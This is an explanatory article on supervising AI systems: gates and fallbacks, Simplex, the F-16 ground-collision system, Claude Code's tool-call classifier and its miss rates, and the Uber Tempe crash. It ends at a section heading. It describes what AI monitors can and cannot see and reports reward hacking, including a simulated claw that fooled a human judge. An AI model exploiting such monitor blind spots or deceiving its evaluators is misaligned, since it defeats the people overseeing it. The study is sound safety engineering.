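# Training AI supervisors and coupling them to the systems they oversee

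## What an AI supervisor is and what coupling means

An AI supervisor is a program or model that checks another AI system and can act on what it finds. It may only record a fault, or it may warn someone, change an action, block it or take over. The system it checks is the supervised system, such as a flight controller, a model that plans a car's path, or a language model that runs commands on a programmer's computer. Human supervisors still do much of this work, but many of these systems act too fast or too often for a person to follow every decision, so engineers give part of the checking to software.

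Control engineers call this arrangement run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a primary controller that nobody can verify to the usual standard. Engineers add a monitor and a backup controller that replaces or modifies the primary controller's commands when safety requires. They then have to prove only that the safety mechanism is sound, and they do not have to repeat the proof when the primary controller changes.

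Coupling is how closely a supervisor is tied to the system it oversees. A supervisor needs information about the system, enough speed to act in time, and the authority to act, all of which favor close coupling. But it also needs enough independence to keep working when the system fails, because a supervisor with the same sensors or training may fail at the same moment.

### Gate and fallback

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that generates trajectories, which are possible paths for a driverless car over the next few moments, and a separate onboard validation layer that verifies them. The validation layer is the model's supervisor. The verification is a gate, a check that an action must pass before it goes ahead. A gate needs a fallback, a safe behaviour to use when the supervisor rejects an action. Waymo (2020) lists the "minimal risk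 condition", a transition to a safe stop, as its fallback.

The same parts appear in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent works through tool calls, which are requests to run a command, fetch a web page or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate classifier that judges each risky call before it runs. If the classifier rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is available.

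*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* puts gate and fallback into one rule. Let *u*_des be the command the primary controller wants, *u*_b the command of a verified backup controller, and *u*_act the command that reaches the machine. Then, in the notation of *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021):

*u*_act = *u*_des if the predicted next state lies in the safe set; otherwise *u*_act = *u*_b.

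A gate depends on the safe set, which includes only states from which the fallback can still prevent a violation. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, driving at it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it has broken no rule yet, but it is outside the safe set because braking can no longer prevent a crash. A gate therefore has to test whether the fallback would still work after the next action, since a violation can't be prevented once it is visible.

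### The four respects of coupling

| Respect | From loose to tight |
|---|---|
| What the supervisor sees | outputs; stated reasoning; internal activations |
| When it acts | afterwards; alongside; before the action |
| What it may do | log; warn; correct; veto; take over |
| Its training | separate; on the system's outputs; joint; as the system's source of reward |

Giving a supervisor more information can make it worse. Anthropic's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The developers withheld the agent's own prose because it might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results of tool calls because attackers plant hostile instructions there. When they added both back, the classifier did worse on a set of real overreaching actions. When they instead showed it only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that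 users had plainly asked for. Withholding the prose and results also leaves the classifier unable to check some actions. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves the general limit behind that tradeoff. If two histories look the same to a monitor but require different answers, no monitor with only that view can get both right. It can reject both to be safe, but then it rejects the acceptable one too. For example, without the label that ties an approval to a task, a monitor can mistake approval for one task for approval of another.

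In timing, the loosest coupling is review after the agent has acted. IT Brief Australia describes a monitor at OpenAI that reviewed tens of millions of sessions by the company's internal coding agents over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. A supervisor can also run alongside the agent. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) simulates one that follows an agent step by step and is triggered when, for instance, the agent stays in the same state for five steps. The monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) is more tightly coupled. It suspends each tool call, works out the state the call would produce, and blocks the call if the policy forbids that state.

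Only this last arrangement can prevent an effect, and Ferrando gives the conditions for doing so. Every effect must pass through the gate. The gate must check each effect individually against what has actually happened so far, and reject every unsafe one. If the gate rejects an action or the supervisor breaks down, the action must not go ahead. Few deployed gates meet all these conditions. Claude Code, for example, lets file reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier to save time, on the grounds that a programmer can review and undo such edits.

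A supervisor's authority can range from writing a log entry to taking the controls. Correction falls between a warning and a veto or takeover. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish designs that switch to a backup controller from designs that alter the command as little as safety allows. How much authority a supervisor should have depends partly on how often it is wrong. The monitor in *Automata from Agent Traces* caught 11.3% of failing runs when its threshold was high enough to give no false alarms, which the paper describes as suitable for automatic intervention such as resetting the agent. At a lower threshold it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were right, which the paper describes as good enough to alert a person. The 86.4% figure can mislead, because if most runs fail, most alarms will be right even if the monitor can't tell failing runs from successful ones. For one of the agents in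 the study, the reported gain over such a baseline was only about 2%.

Training allows the most degrees of coupling. At the loosest, the supervisor is developed independently of the system. Hobbs and colleagues, for example, want a safety mechanism that works regardless of the primary controller's internal design. Developers can couple the two more closely by fitting the supervisor to records of the system's behavior. *Automata from Agent Traces* does this by setting its thresholds from earlier runs of the agent. In joint training, the supervisor and the system each learn from the other's output. The coupling is tightest when the supervisor's verdict is the reward from which the system learns. Waymo uses such a supervisor, the Critic, to help supply the rewards and penalties that train the Driver, the model that plans the path, in simulation. Both are built from the same foundation model.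 Waymo's validation layer is a separate component, but it is unclear how independent its information is, because the foundation model that generates trajectories also generates signals for validating them.

A supervisor can be tightly coupled on some of the four scales and loosely coupled on others. Anthropic's classifier is tightly coupled in that it acts before the agent does and can veto the action, but loosely coupled in that it sees very little. Both the classifier and the agent it checks run on Claude models, so the classifier's limited view does not make it distant from the agent in training.

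### Oversight, control and AI delegates

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish between "control" and "oversight" of AI, two terms that laws and company policies often use interchangeably. Control is operational, takes place before or during a system's operation, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either takes place after the event or belongs to policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair them or create incentives against future ones. They call the two together "supervision". By these definitions, the gate in Claude Code is control and a review of yesterday's logs is oversight. They add that oversight meant to prevent harm always needs some control behind it, because an alarm prevents harm only if someone or something can act on it.

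Whether a check counts as oversight or control depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. Managers can describe the inspector as oversight of the line, or as a control inside a larger system that includes both. The choice affects who documents and answers for what, but not whether a faulty product leaves the building, so the inspector's position on the timing and authority scales is more useful to an engineer than the label.

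In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo draw a different distinction, based on who does the judging. They define a delegate as an AI that makes decisions on a person's behalf within an assigned task. They argue that people alone cannot supervise such systems for long, because more capable systems behave in ways that are harder to judge, and training can reward them for fooling the judge. In one experiment they cite, a human rewarded a simulated robot claw for grasping a ball, and the system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it.

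AI can help people supervise AI systems in two ways. The first is as a tool. A reward model, for example, imitates human evaluations so that training can run for billions of steps, and interpretability tools try to explain how a network reaches its decisions. The second is as a supervisor. People can hand the supervision to another AI delegate, which a further delegate might supervise in turn. Tallinn and Ngo call this recursive supervision. Their main example is Debate, in which two models argue for opposite conclusions and a human judges. Each model has an incentive to expose flaws in the other's argument, but the method works only if flaws in a deceptive argument are easy enough to find and the human can tell whether an alleged flaw is real.

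With a tool, a person still makes the judgment, at least at the start. Tallinn and Ngo note that when people stopped giving reward models fresh feedback, agents found bad behaviour that scored well. A delegate is an AI that makes the judgment itself, so someone has to ask how reliable it is. Anthropic's classifier is close to a delegate. It takes the human approver's place, interprets what the user meant, and brings a person back only after repeated refusals.

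### Misses and false alarms

Two rates measure a supervisor's reliability. The miss rate is the share of the system's real errors that the supervisor lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that it rejects. Lowering one usually raises the other. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first stage is fast and is instructed to block when in doubt. It rejected 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of 52 real overreaching actions. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flags. With both stages, the false alarm rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. Because there were only 52 overreaching actions in the sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

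A miss rate also depends on which errors are tested. The same two-stage classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to smuggle data out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test in which the classifier missed 11% of planted dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid testers who saw the same commands in approval prompts missed 86%. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, the share of dangerous commands the testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, and the classifier showed no such decline.

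Suppose a system errs once in 1,000 decisions and its supervisor misses 10% of errors. Then

1/1,000 × 10% = 1/10,000,

so one decision in 10,000 is an error that gets through. But suppose the developers measured the 10% on test errors, and the supervisor misses 60% of the errors this system really makes, perhaps because both models learned from similar data and find the same cases hard. Now 6 decisions in 10,000 are uncaught errors, six times as many, although nothing in the supervisor's test results has changed. Independence is the degree to which the supervisor's misses are unrelated to the system's errors, and researchers have measured how far language models fall short of it.

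False alarms can be the larger number even when their rate is low. Keep the 10% miss rate, add a 1% false alarm rate, and take a million decisions:

| | Supervisor rejects | Supervisor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 errors | 900 | 100 |
| 999,000 acceptable decisions | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Of 10,890 alarms, 900 are real, about one in twelve. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. The effect of a false alarm depends on the fallback. In Claude Code the agent usually has to make one more attempt, while a car can end up braking hard in front of the vehicle behind it.

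The arithmetic assumes that every decision reaches the supervisor and that catching an error always prevents the harm. Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure that drops both assumptions: coverage × detection × remediation. If 80% of errors reach the supervisor, the supervisor detects 90% of those, and the fallback works in 95% of the detected cases, the arrangement stops about 68% of errors.

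### The time budget

Remediation often fails because it comes too late. The time budget is the time between the first sign of a hazard and the last moment at which the fallback still works, meaning the moment by which it must have taken effect. Write *d* for the time the supervisor takes to detect the hazard, *c* for the time it takes to decide, *f* for the time the fallback takes, and *B* for the budget. The supervisor can prevent the harm only if

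*d* + *c* + *f* ≤ *B*.

Suppose a car is travelling at speed *v* towards an obstacle at distance *s*, and its brakes slow it at a rate *a*. The car covers *v*(*d* + *c*) during detection and decision, then *v*²/2*a* while braking, and the total must not exceed *s*. Dividing by *v* gives *d* + *c* + *v*/2*a* ≤ *s*/*v*. The budget, *s*/*v*, is the time to impact at the present speed, and braking uses *v*/2*a* of it. At 50 km/h, with the obstacle 30 metres away and hard braking at 8 m/s², the budget is 2.2 seconds and braking uses 0.9, which leaves 1.3 seconds for detection and decision. At 100 km/h the budget is 1.1 seconds and braking alone needs 1.7, so even an instantaneous supervisor could not prevent the crash.

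Manheim and Homewood call the general failure a speed mismatch, in which harm arrives before the control system can react, or before a person can understand what is happening and respond. Road-vehicle rules and standards give numerical values for some of these terms. The condition is much easier to meet for a coding agent, because the gate holds the command and refusing it is already the fallback. The time budget is then however long the user will wait.

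A supervisor may still miss its deadline, so its designers have to decide beforehand what happens then. In Ferrando's terms, a gate that fails open lets the action through without a verdict, and one that fails closed blocks it. For a command that deletes files, failing closed causes a delay. But a moving car can't pause while it waits for a verdict, so failing closed means starting to stop the car before the verdict arrives. A slow supervisor therefore causes additional false alarms.

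## Aircraft ground collision avoidance: a simple supervisor around an untrusted controller

An aircraft in flight also cannot stop and wait for its supervisor to decide, so the supervisor has to start the recovery while there is still room to finish it. Engineers often base such supervisors on the Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s. The F-16 fighter has such a supervisor, which takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

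### Two controllers and a switch

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes the classic Simplex design, a form of run time assurance in which the unverified primary controller is called the advanced controller. Engineers certify in advance that the simpler backup keeps the machine inside a safe region. They also certify a decision module, which reads the machine's state at regular intervals and selects which controller's command to use.

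The decision module follows the same switching rule as in spacecraft docking. When it rejects a command, the backup takes over immediately. The backup can still rescue the aircraft from its present state because the previous check confirmed this. The same holds at every later check, so the aircraft stays safe whatever the advanced controller proposes, provided that the aircraft starts in a safe state and the predictions are accurate.

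The states from which the backup can rescue the machine form the recoverable set. Write *C* for the states that break no rule, which for an aircraft means every state above the ground, and *φ*(*t*, *x*) for the state the machine reaches *t* seconds after the backup takes over in state *x*. Then

*R* = { *x* : *φ*(*t*, *x*) is in *C* for all *t* ≥ 0 }.

This is the safe set from the docking rule, with the backup included in its definition, so a different backup gives a different *R*. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "viability kernel" for the largest set that any controller could protect. A simple backup usually protects less than that, because in some states only a more complex manoeuvre than the certified one would save the aircraft. The decision module has to switch to the backup before the aircraft reaches those states, so a simple backup limits what the advanced controller can do.

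Engineers can't simulate a recovery for all *t* ≥ 0, so they simulate a limited time and require the recovery to end in a state they already know is safe indefinitely, such as a parked car or an aircraft circling at a safe height. They can compute *R* in advance, which makes each check fast, but the computation becomes intractable for complicated machines. Or they can simulate the backup from the current state at every check, which handles changing surroundings better, but the prediction gets less reliable the further ahead it runs.

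The limit can be a battery level instead of a distance. Phan and colleagues apply Simplex to a small ground rover that must never run out of power. The backup for its mission planner sends the rover back to the last charging station, so the switch has to happen while the battery still holds enough energy for the return. The navigation software guarantees that the return trip will use no more energy than the outward trip did, but only while the navigator's own backup is steering. The navigator therefore has to switch when the planner does, or the rover could be stranded even if each supervisor worked correctly on its own.

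### What slow checking costs

The advanced controller can take any action between two checks. To account for this, Phan and colleagues' test requires that every state the machine could reach before the next check is safe, and that every state it could be in at that check is recoverable.

For an aircraft near the ground the test reduces to a short sum. Suppose it is descending at speed *s*, the backup can pull up with acceleration *a*, and the decision module checks every *T* seconds. The pull-up uses *s*²/(2*a*) of height before the descent stops. If the decision module leaves the controls alone until the next check, the aircraft loses another *sT* first. So it may do that only while the height *h* satisfies

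*h* ≥ *sT* + *s*²/(2*a*).

If *s* = 100 m/s and *a* = 40 m/s², the pull-up needs 125 metres. A 5g pull with the wings level delivers about 40 m/s², since 1g of it only holds the aircraft up. The decision module must act below 135 metres with a check every tenth of a second, and below 225 metres with a check every second.

The sum assumes that the aircraft keeps a steady descent until the next check. An untrusted controller might push the nose down instead. If it can add 10 m/s² of downward acceleration during the interval, the aircraft loses more height while waiting and is also falling faster when the pull-up starts:

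| Check interval | Switching height, steady descent | Switching height, controller pushes down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 135 m | 138 m |
| 0.5 s | 175 m | 189 m |
| 1 s | 225 m | 256 m |

A pilot who plans to level off from this descent by starting the pull-up at 180 metres has 55 metres to spare. A supervisor that checks ten times a second never interferes, but one that checks once a second has to take over before the pilot acts. The pilot experiences this as a false alarm, although the supervisor has made no error of judgment. Safe-distance rules for cars include the same term for waiting time.

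### Auto GCAS on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies Simplex with a human pilot as the advanced controller. The backup is a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the software predicts a collision from navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map, and commands the manoeuvre at the last instant. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the software returns control to the pilot.

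In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning called out his altitude and then told him to pull up. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and brought the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had recognised the danger at 12,500 feet, well before the software acted, but could not prevent a crash himself because he could not move the student's controls.

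A recovery can need to start thousands of feet up, because the height that a pull-up uses grows with the square of the descent speed. The student was descending at more than 270 metres a second, which makes *s*²/(2*a*) at least about 910 metres, or 3,000 feet. The formula is too simple for a steep dive, where the aircraft has to turn through a large angle, but it gives the right order of magnitude. Popular Science describes two more rescues of unconscious pilots, over Nevada in 2020, in which the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground.

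### Tuning it to stay out of the way

The developers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third, an order that Hobbs and colleagues admit seems backwards for a collision avoidance system. They chose it because pilots could turn the system off. During development, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up", an automatic climb when the aircraft was not going to hit the ground, would probably lead pilots to do so. A supervisor that prevents 98% of crashes when it is on would prevent only 49% if pilots switched it off on half of their flights.

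To find out when an intervention is needless, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly at the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and start an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. After each run, the pilots rated the timing and their own anxiety. The researchers measured the timing as "time available", the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and chose 1.5 seconds as the threshold. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so Auto GCAS does not interfere with the pilot if it acts with less time remaining.

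That figure leaves a narrow window. In the example above, a supervisor that checks once a second may have to act up to a full second early. That uses two thirds of the 1.5 seconds before the designers allow for any error in the map, the navigation or the time the aircraft takes to roll. A supervisor that checks every tenth of a second uses a fifteenth. Frequent checking allows a supervisor with full authority to go nearly unnoticed in normal flying.

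Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying, interrupt a recovery, or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch increased pilots' trust in the system, as did knowing that it was 98% reliable. Using a single, familiar manoeuvre also helped. A computer could often find a better escape route for a particular valley, but pilots recognise a roll and pull from their training, and engineers can verify one manoeuvre far more thoroughly than an unlimited number.

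Auto GCAS stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, and whenever a component it depends on has failed. In the terms used earlier for agent gates, it fails open, meaning that a failed component leaves the pilot without protection. The designers preferred this because the fallback is itself a violent manoeuvre. If the navigation unit can no longer determine which way is up, an active system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

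Coupling the supervisor to the aircraft's own systems makes it less independent, because some faults disable the supervisor at the moment they endanger the aircraft. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V without Auto GCAS crashed into the sea, and many people asked whether the system would have saved the pilot. A former instructor cautioned in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that Auto GCAS takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed. The supervisor's ability to take control also has to be engineered into the aircraft. Taiwan's older jets have analogue flight controls, so the manufacturer had to develop a partly digital version before any software could take over the stick.

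The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop both this system and a version that also avoids other aircraft, whose algorithms it tested successfully in flight in 2017. A map can supply the position of the ground, but other aircraft move, so the newer version needs them to share their positions. At the time of AFRL's account, the aircraft still lacked a suitable encrypted data link for doing this.

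### The record

Before Auto GCAS, the US Air Force was losing two or three F-16s a year to ground collisions. DefenceTalk gives 34 such accidents between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. The developers finished testing in autumn 2010 with 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 flights and no failures, according to the U.S. Air Force. If the true failure rate had been as high as 0.2%, the chance of seeing no failures would have been only about 4%. However, planned test dives don't fully represent real emergencies.

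The Air Force began fielding the system in late 2014 and had it on more than 600 F-16s by 2016. AFRL counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved up to July 2020. The latest figure is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will start fitting the system to two of its aircraft types.

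These counts come from the organisations that make and use the system, and each depends on a guess about what would have happened without it. That guess is usually good when the pilot was unconscious, but not always. NOWnews reports that in December 2025 another Taiwanese pilot blacked out at 20,000 feet in a jet without Auto GCAS, fell to 6,000 feet, regained consciousness after repeated radio calls from his wingman, and flew home. If his jet had had the system, the dive might have been counted as a save. A count of saves also leaves out needless fly-ups and any crashes the system failed to prevent. Even so, a dozen recoveries are hard to explain by luck when ground collisions had caused about three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

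### Checking the backup at run time

Auto GCAS needs only one certified manoeuvre. Many machines have no such obvious backup, and if their motion or limits are nonlinear, engineers have no direct method for building one and proving it correct. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for that proof by having the decision module check every plan from the backup controller before relying on it. The backup can therefore be a neural network, even one that produces incorrect plans.

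The procedure starts with a stored plan that is known to be safe indefinitely, such as every aircraft flying in its own circle. The advanced controller proposes its next command, and the backup controller builds a plan that begins with this command and continues with a recovery. The decision module then simulates the whole plan. If the new plan stays within the limits and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely, it replaces the stored plan, and the machine carries out its first command. If the new plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command of the stored plan. The advanced controller can propose another command at the following step.

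The safety proof is short. The stored plan is safe at the start, only another safe plan can replace it, and the machine only ever executes the stored plan. Bad output from either controller therefore cannot cause a violation, provided the decision module is correct and the model of the machine is accurate. A second theorem states that the advanced controller keeps control throughout, without interference, if it proposes only recoverable commands, the backup always finds a safe plan where one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

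Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two simulations. In the first, robots on the edge of a circle had to cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. The researchers deliberately weakened the controllers by cutting their calculations short. With seven robots, the backup at one point produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The decision module rejected it and used the stored plan to keep the robots apart. With twelve robots, the module rejected ten plans, and all the robots still reached their targets without coming closer than 1.724 units to each other.

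The second simulation used F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup came from neural networks that compress a collision avoidance system for drones. That system handles two aircraft at a time, and the researchers stretched it to larger groups. They compared the networks acting directly with the same networks inside Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart:

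| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

In the four-aircraft case, the networks alone kept all the aircraft safe, but only by sending them on wide detours. With run-time checks, the aircraft flew much closer to the advanced controller's straight-line paths. In the fifteen-aircraft case, the half-foot margin beyond the 1,500-foot limit is too small to absorb an error in the model, so the protection has to come from the limit itself, which is three times the distance that counts as a near collision.

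Run-time checking also moves the difficulty from proof to computing speed. For the seven robots, a check that allowed for sensor errors took about 1.5 milliseconds. A laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, and the controllers chose a new manoeuvre every two seconds. In two seconds, that laptop can simulate 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft, but only about 7 seconds for each of fifteen. An aircraft on the edge of the 90,000-foot circle needs about 56 seconds just to reach the centre. A live version for fifteen aircraft would probably need many processors or much faster code. Without them, checks would finish late and the aircraft would keep flying stored plans, which is safe but would not get them to their destinations. A car can likewise keep a safe plan ready while a slow language model is still computing its next action.

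More recent work has focused on the system around the switch. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) run a neural controller and its supervisor on one chip, in compartments separated by a small piece of software called a hypervisor. The sensors, motors, backup and monitor all belong to the protected compartment, so the backup can still drive the machine if the neural network's side crashes, is taken over by an attacker or responds too late. The researchers demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum and a small rover.

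Such a partition does not help if the supervisor misunderstands the scene. Auto GCAS works with a position, a speed and a map, while a driverless car has to infer from camera images where the pedestrians are. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the run-time safety layer for machines that use large pretrained models. In its design, the learned perception software would give the supervisor an explicit description of objects and distances, together with its uncertainty, and report "unknown" when it cannot tell. The supervisor needs this description to judge whether a state is recoverable, so an undetected pedestrian makes a dangerous state look safe.

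### Training a controller with its supervisor switched on

A controller can learn with a safety system active, as the student pilot over Arizona did. In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, receives a reward or penalty for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward. Early in training, it tries many bad actions. Hobbs and colleagues describe two common ways to make this safer. Developers can change what the learner optimises so that it avoids risk, or they can put a run-time supervisor, which researchers call a shield, between the learner and the machine. The shield replaces any command that would take the machine out of the recoverable set, and training continues from the state that follows.

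Nesti and colleagues say one benefit of their architecture is that developers can train a neural controller directly on the physical machine. This is clearly attractive to anyone with only one robot. Without a shield, developers have to do the dangerous part of training in a simulator, and the controller also learns the simulator's errors.

The worry is that the controller will learn to lean on the shield. Suppose a drone can take a cautious route worth 8 points or a low shortcut worth 10, and that the shortcut ends in a crash, for a total of −100, unless something intervenes. A shield pulls the drone up in time, at a cost of 1 point for the delay. The best choice for the learner then depends on how its developers set up the training:

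| Training | Cautious route | Shortcut | The learner comes to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 8 | −100 | the cautious route |
| Shield, interventions free | 8 | 9 | the shortcut |
| Shield, 3-point charge for each intervention | 8 | 6 | the cautious route |

In the second row, the learner correctly chooses the shortcut, which is better when the shield is present. The shield will then have to rescue the finished controller on every flight. If the shield fails once in 1,000 interventions, the controller will crash once in 1,000 flights. A cautious controller that strays onto the shortcut once in 100 flights would crash once in 100,000. Simulating the shield's failures during training barely helps, because a crash once in 1,000 attempts lowers the average value of the shortcut only from 9 to about 8.9. The penalty for a crash would have to be nearly ten times larger before the learner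 stopped choosing the shortcut. Penalizing each intervention works better because the learner receives that penalty every time it takes the shortcut.

The developers also have to decide which command to record when the shield overrides the learner. Suppose the learner proposes a dive and the shield substitutes a climb. If the training software attributes the good outcome to the dive, it trains the learner to treat diving as safe. Recording the climb avoids this, but the learner then trains on actions it did not choose, and some learning methods work poorly with such data.

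Adding the shield only at deployment also has drawbacks. A controller that has learned in a simulator to pull up at 180 metres flies safely by itself, but a deployed shield that checks once a second and switches at 225 metres will interrupt every one of those descents. After each interruption, the shield hands back the aircraft in a steep climb that the controller may never have encountered in training. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable if designers do not handle the handovers carefully. A controller trained with the shield on, and penalised for each intervention, can learn when the shield takes over and how to continue afterwards.

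These arguments are based on incentives and use invented scores. The strength of the effect in a real controller will depend on the task and the learning method. Developers can measure it by training one copy of the controller with the shield and one without, running both in a simulator with the shield off, and counting the crashes. They should also count how often the shield intervenes when it is on. They can learn very little from the number of crashes with the shield on, because a good shield brings it close to zero for both careful and reckless controllers.

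## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, where automatic braking was switched off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. The software was driving at about 44 mph, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The sensors first detected Herzberg when she was more than 100 metres away. Three supervisors might then have prevented the crash: Uber's emergency logic, Volvo's built-in automatic braking, and the operator.

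### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) comes from data that the car recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
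| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and along the next lane | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane | software plans to steer around her |
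| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | steering around her is no longer possible; software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | suppression ends; alert sounds and software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | operator takes the steering wheel |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the goal usually assigned to its label. For a vehicle or bicycle, that goal was to follow its lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

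At 2.6 seconds before impact, therefore, the software treated Herzberg as a new "bicycle" with no earlier positions and no apparent movement. A tenth of a second later, it predicted that this bicycle would travel along the next lane. She was walking across the road, nearly at a right angle to the car's path. The lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, had been detecting her for more than two seconds, which was probably long enough to show her direction if the software had linked her positions as those of a single object.

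The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and that label might not have been enough, because Uber had not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software could project the path of a pedestrian crossing there from their speed, but only while it kept labelling them a pedestrian. Uber knew about the hazard, since it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers.

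The three supervisors differed in what they could see and do:

| Supervisor | What it saw | When it could act | What it was allowed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's emergency logic | the driving software's labels and predicted paths | 1.2 seconds before impact, followed by a one-second wait | brake hard only if that would prevent the collision |
| Volvo's factory system | its own radar and camera data | in simulation, warning at 2.5 seconds and braking at 1.4 | nothing while Uber's software drove |
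| Operator | the road, when she looked at it | at any time | brake, steer or switch the software off |

### Uber's emergency logic

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and allowed it to build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision needed more than that, the software classed the situation as an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the suppression began. Uber told investigators it had introduced this delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently.

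That concern was reasonable. Software with such unstable labels probably also detected hazards that did not exist, and a car that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind. Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking.

Even without the suppression, the software detected the emergency too late for the car to stop within Uber's braking limits. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 m/s. To stop from that speed at a constant 7 m/s², it would have had to start braking *v*/2*a*, or 1.4 seconds, before impact. The brakes would also have needed 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². With both limits, the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact, when the software still predicted that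 a bicycle would stay in the next lane. By a rough calculation, braking at 1.2 seconds within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph.

The rule also made hard braking unlikely in a real emergency. An emergency was defined as a situation in which the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, but after the one-second wait, the software would brake hard only if the permitted braking could now prevent one. That could happen if the pedestrian moved out of the way or the first alarm was wrong. Otherwise, the car was now closer to her. The software was not allowed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

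Auto GCAS, the F-16 system, also delays acting to avoid needless interventions, but only while there is still enough time to recover. Uber's software began its delay when the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent a collision. The NTSB accepted that a short suppression could be reasonable in experimental software, but found that the system added to the danger by not braking even when that would have made a crash less severe.

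### Volvo's factory braking

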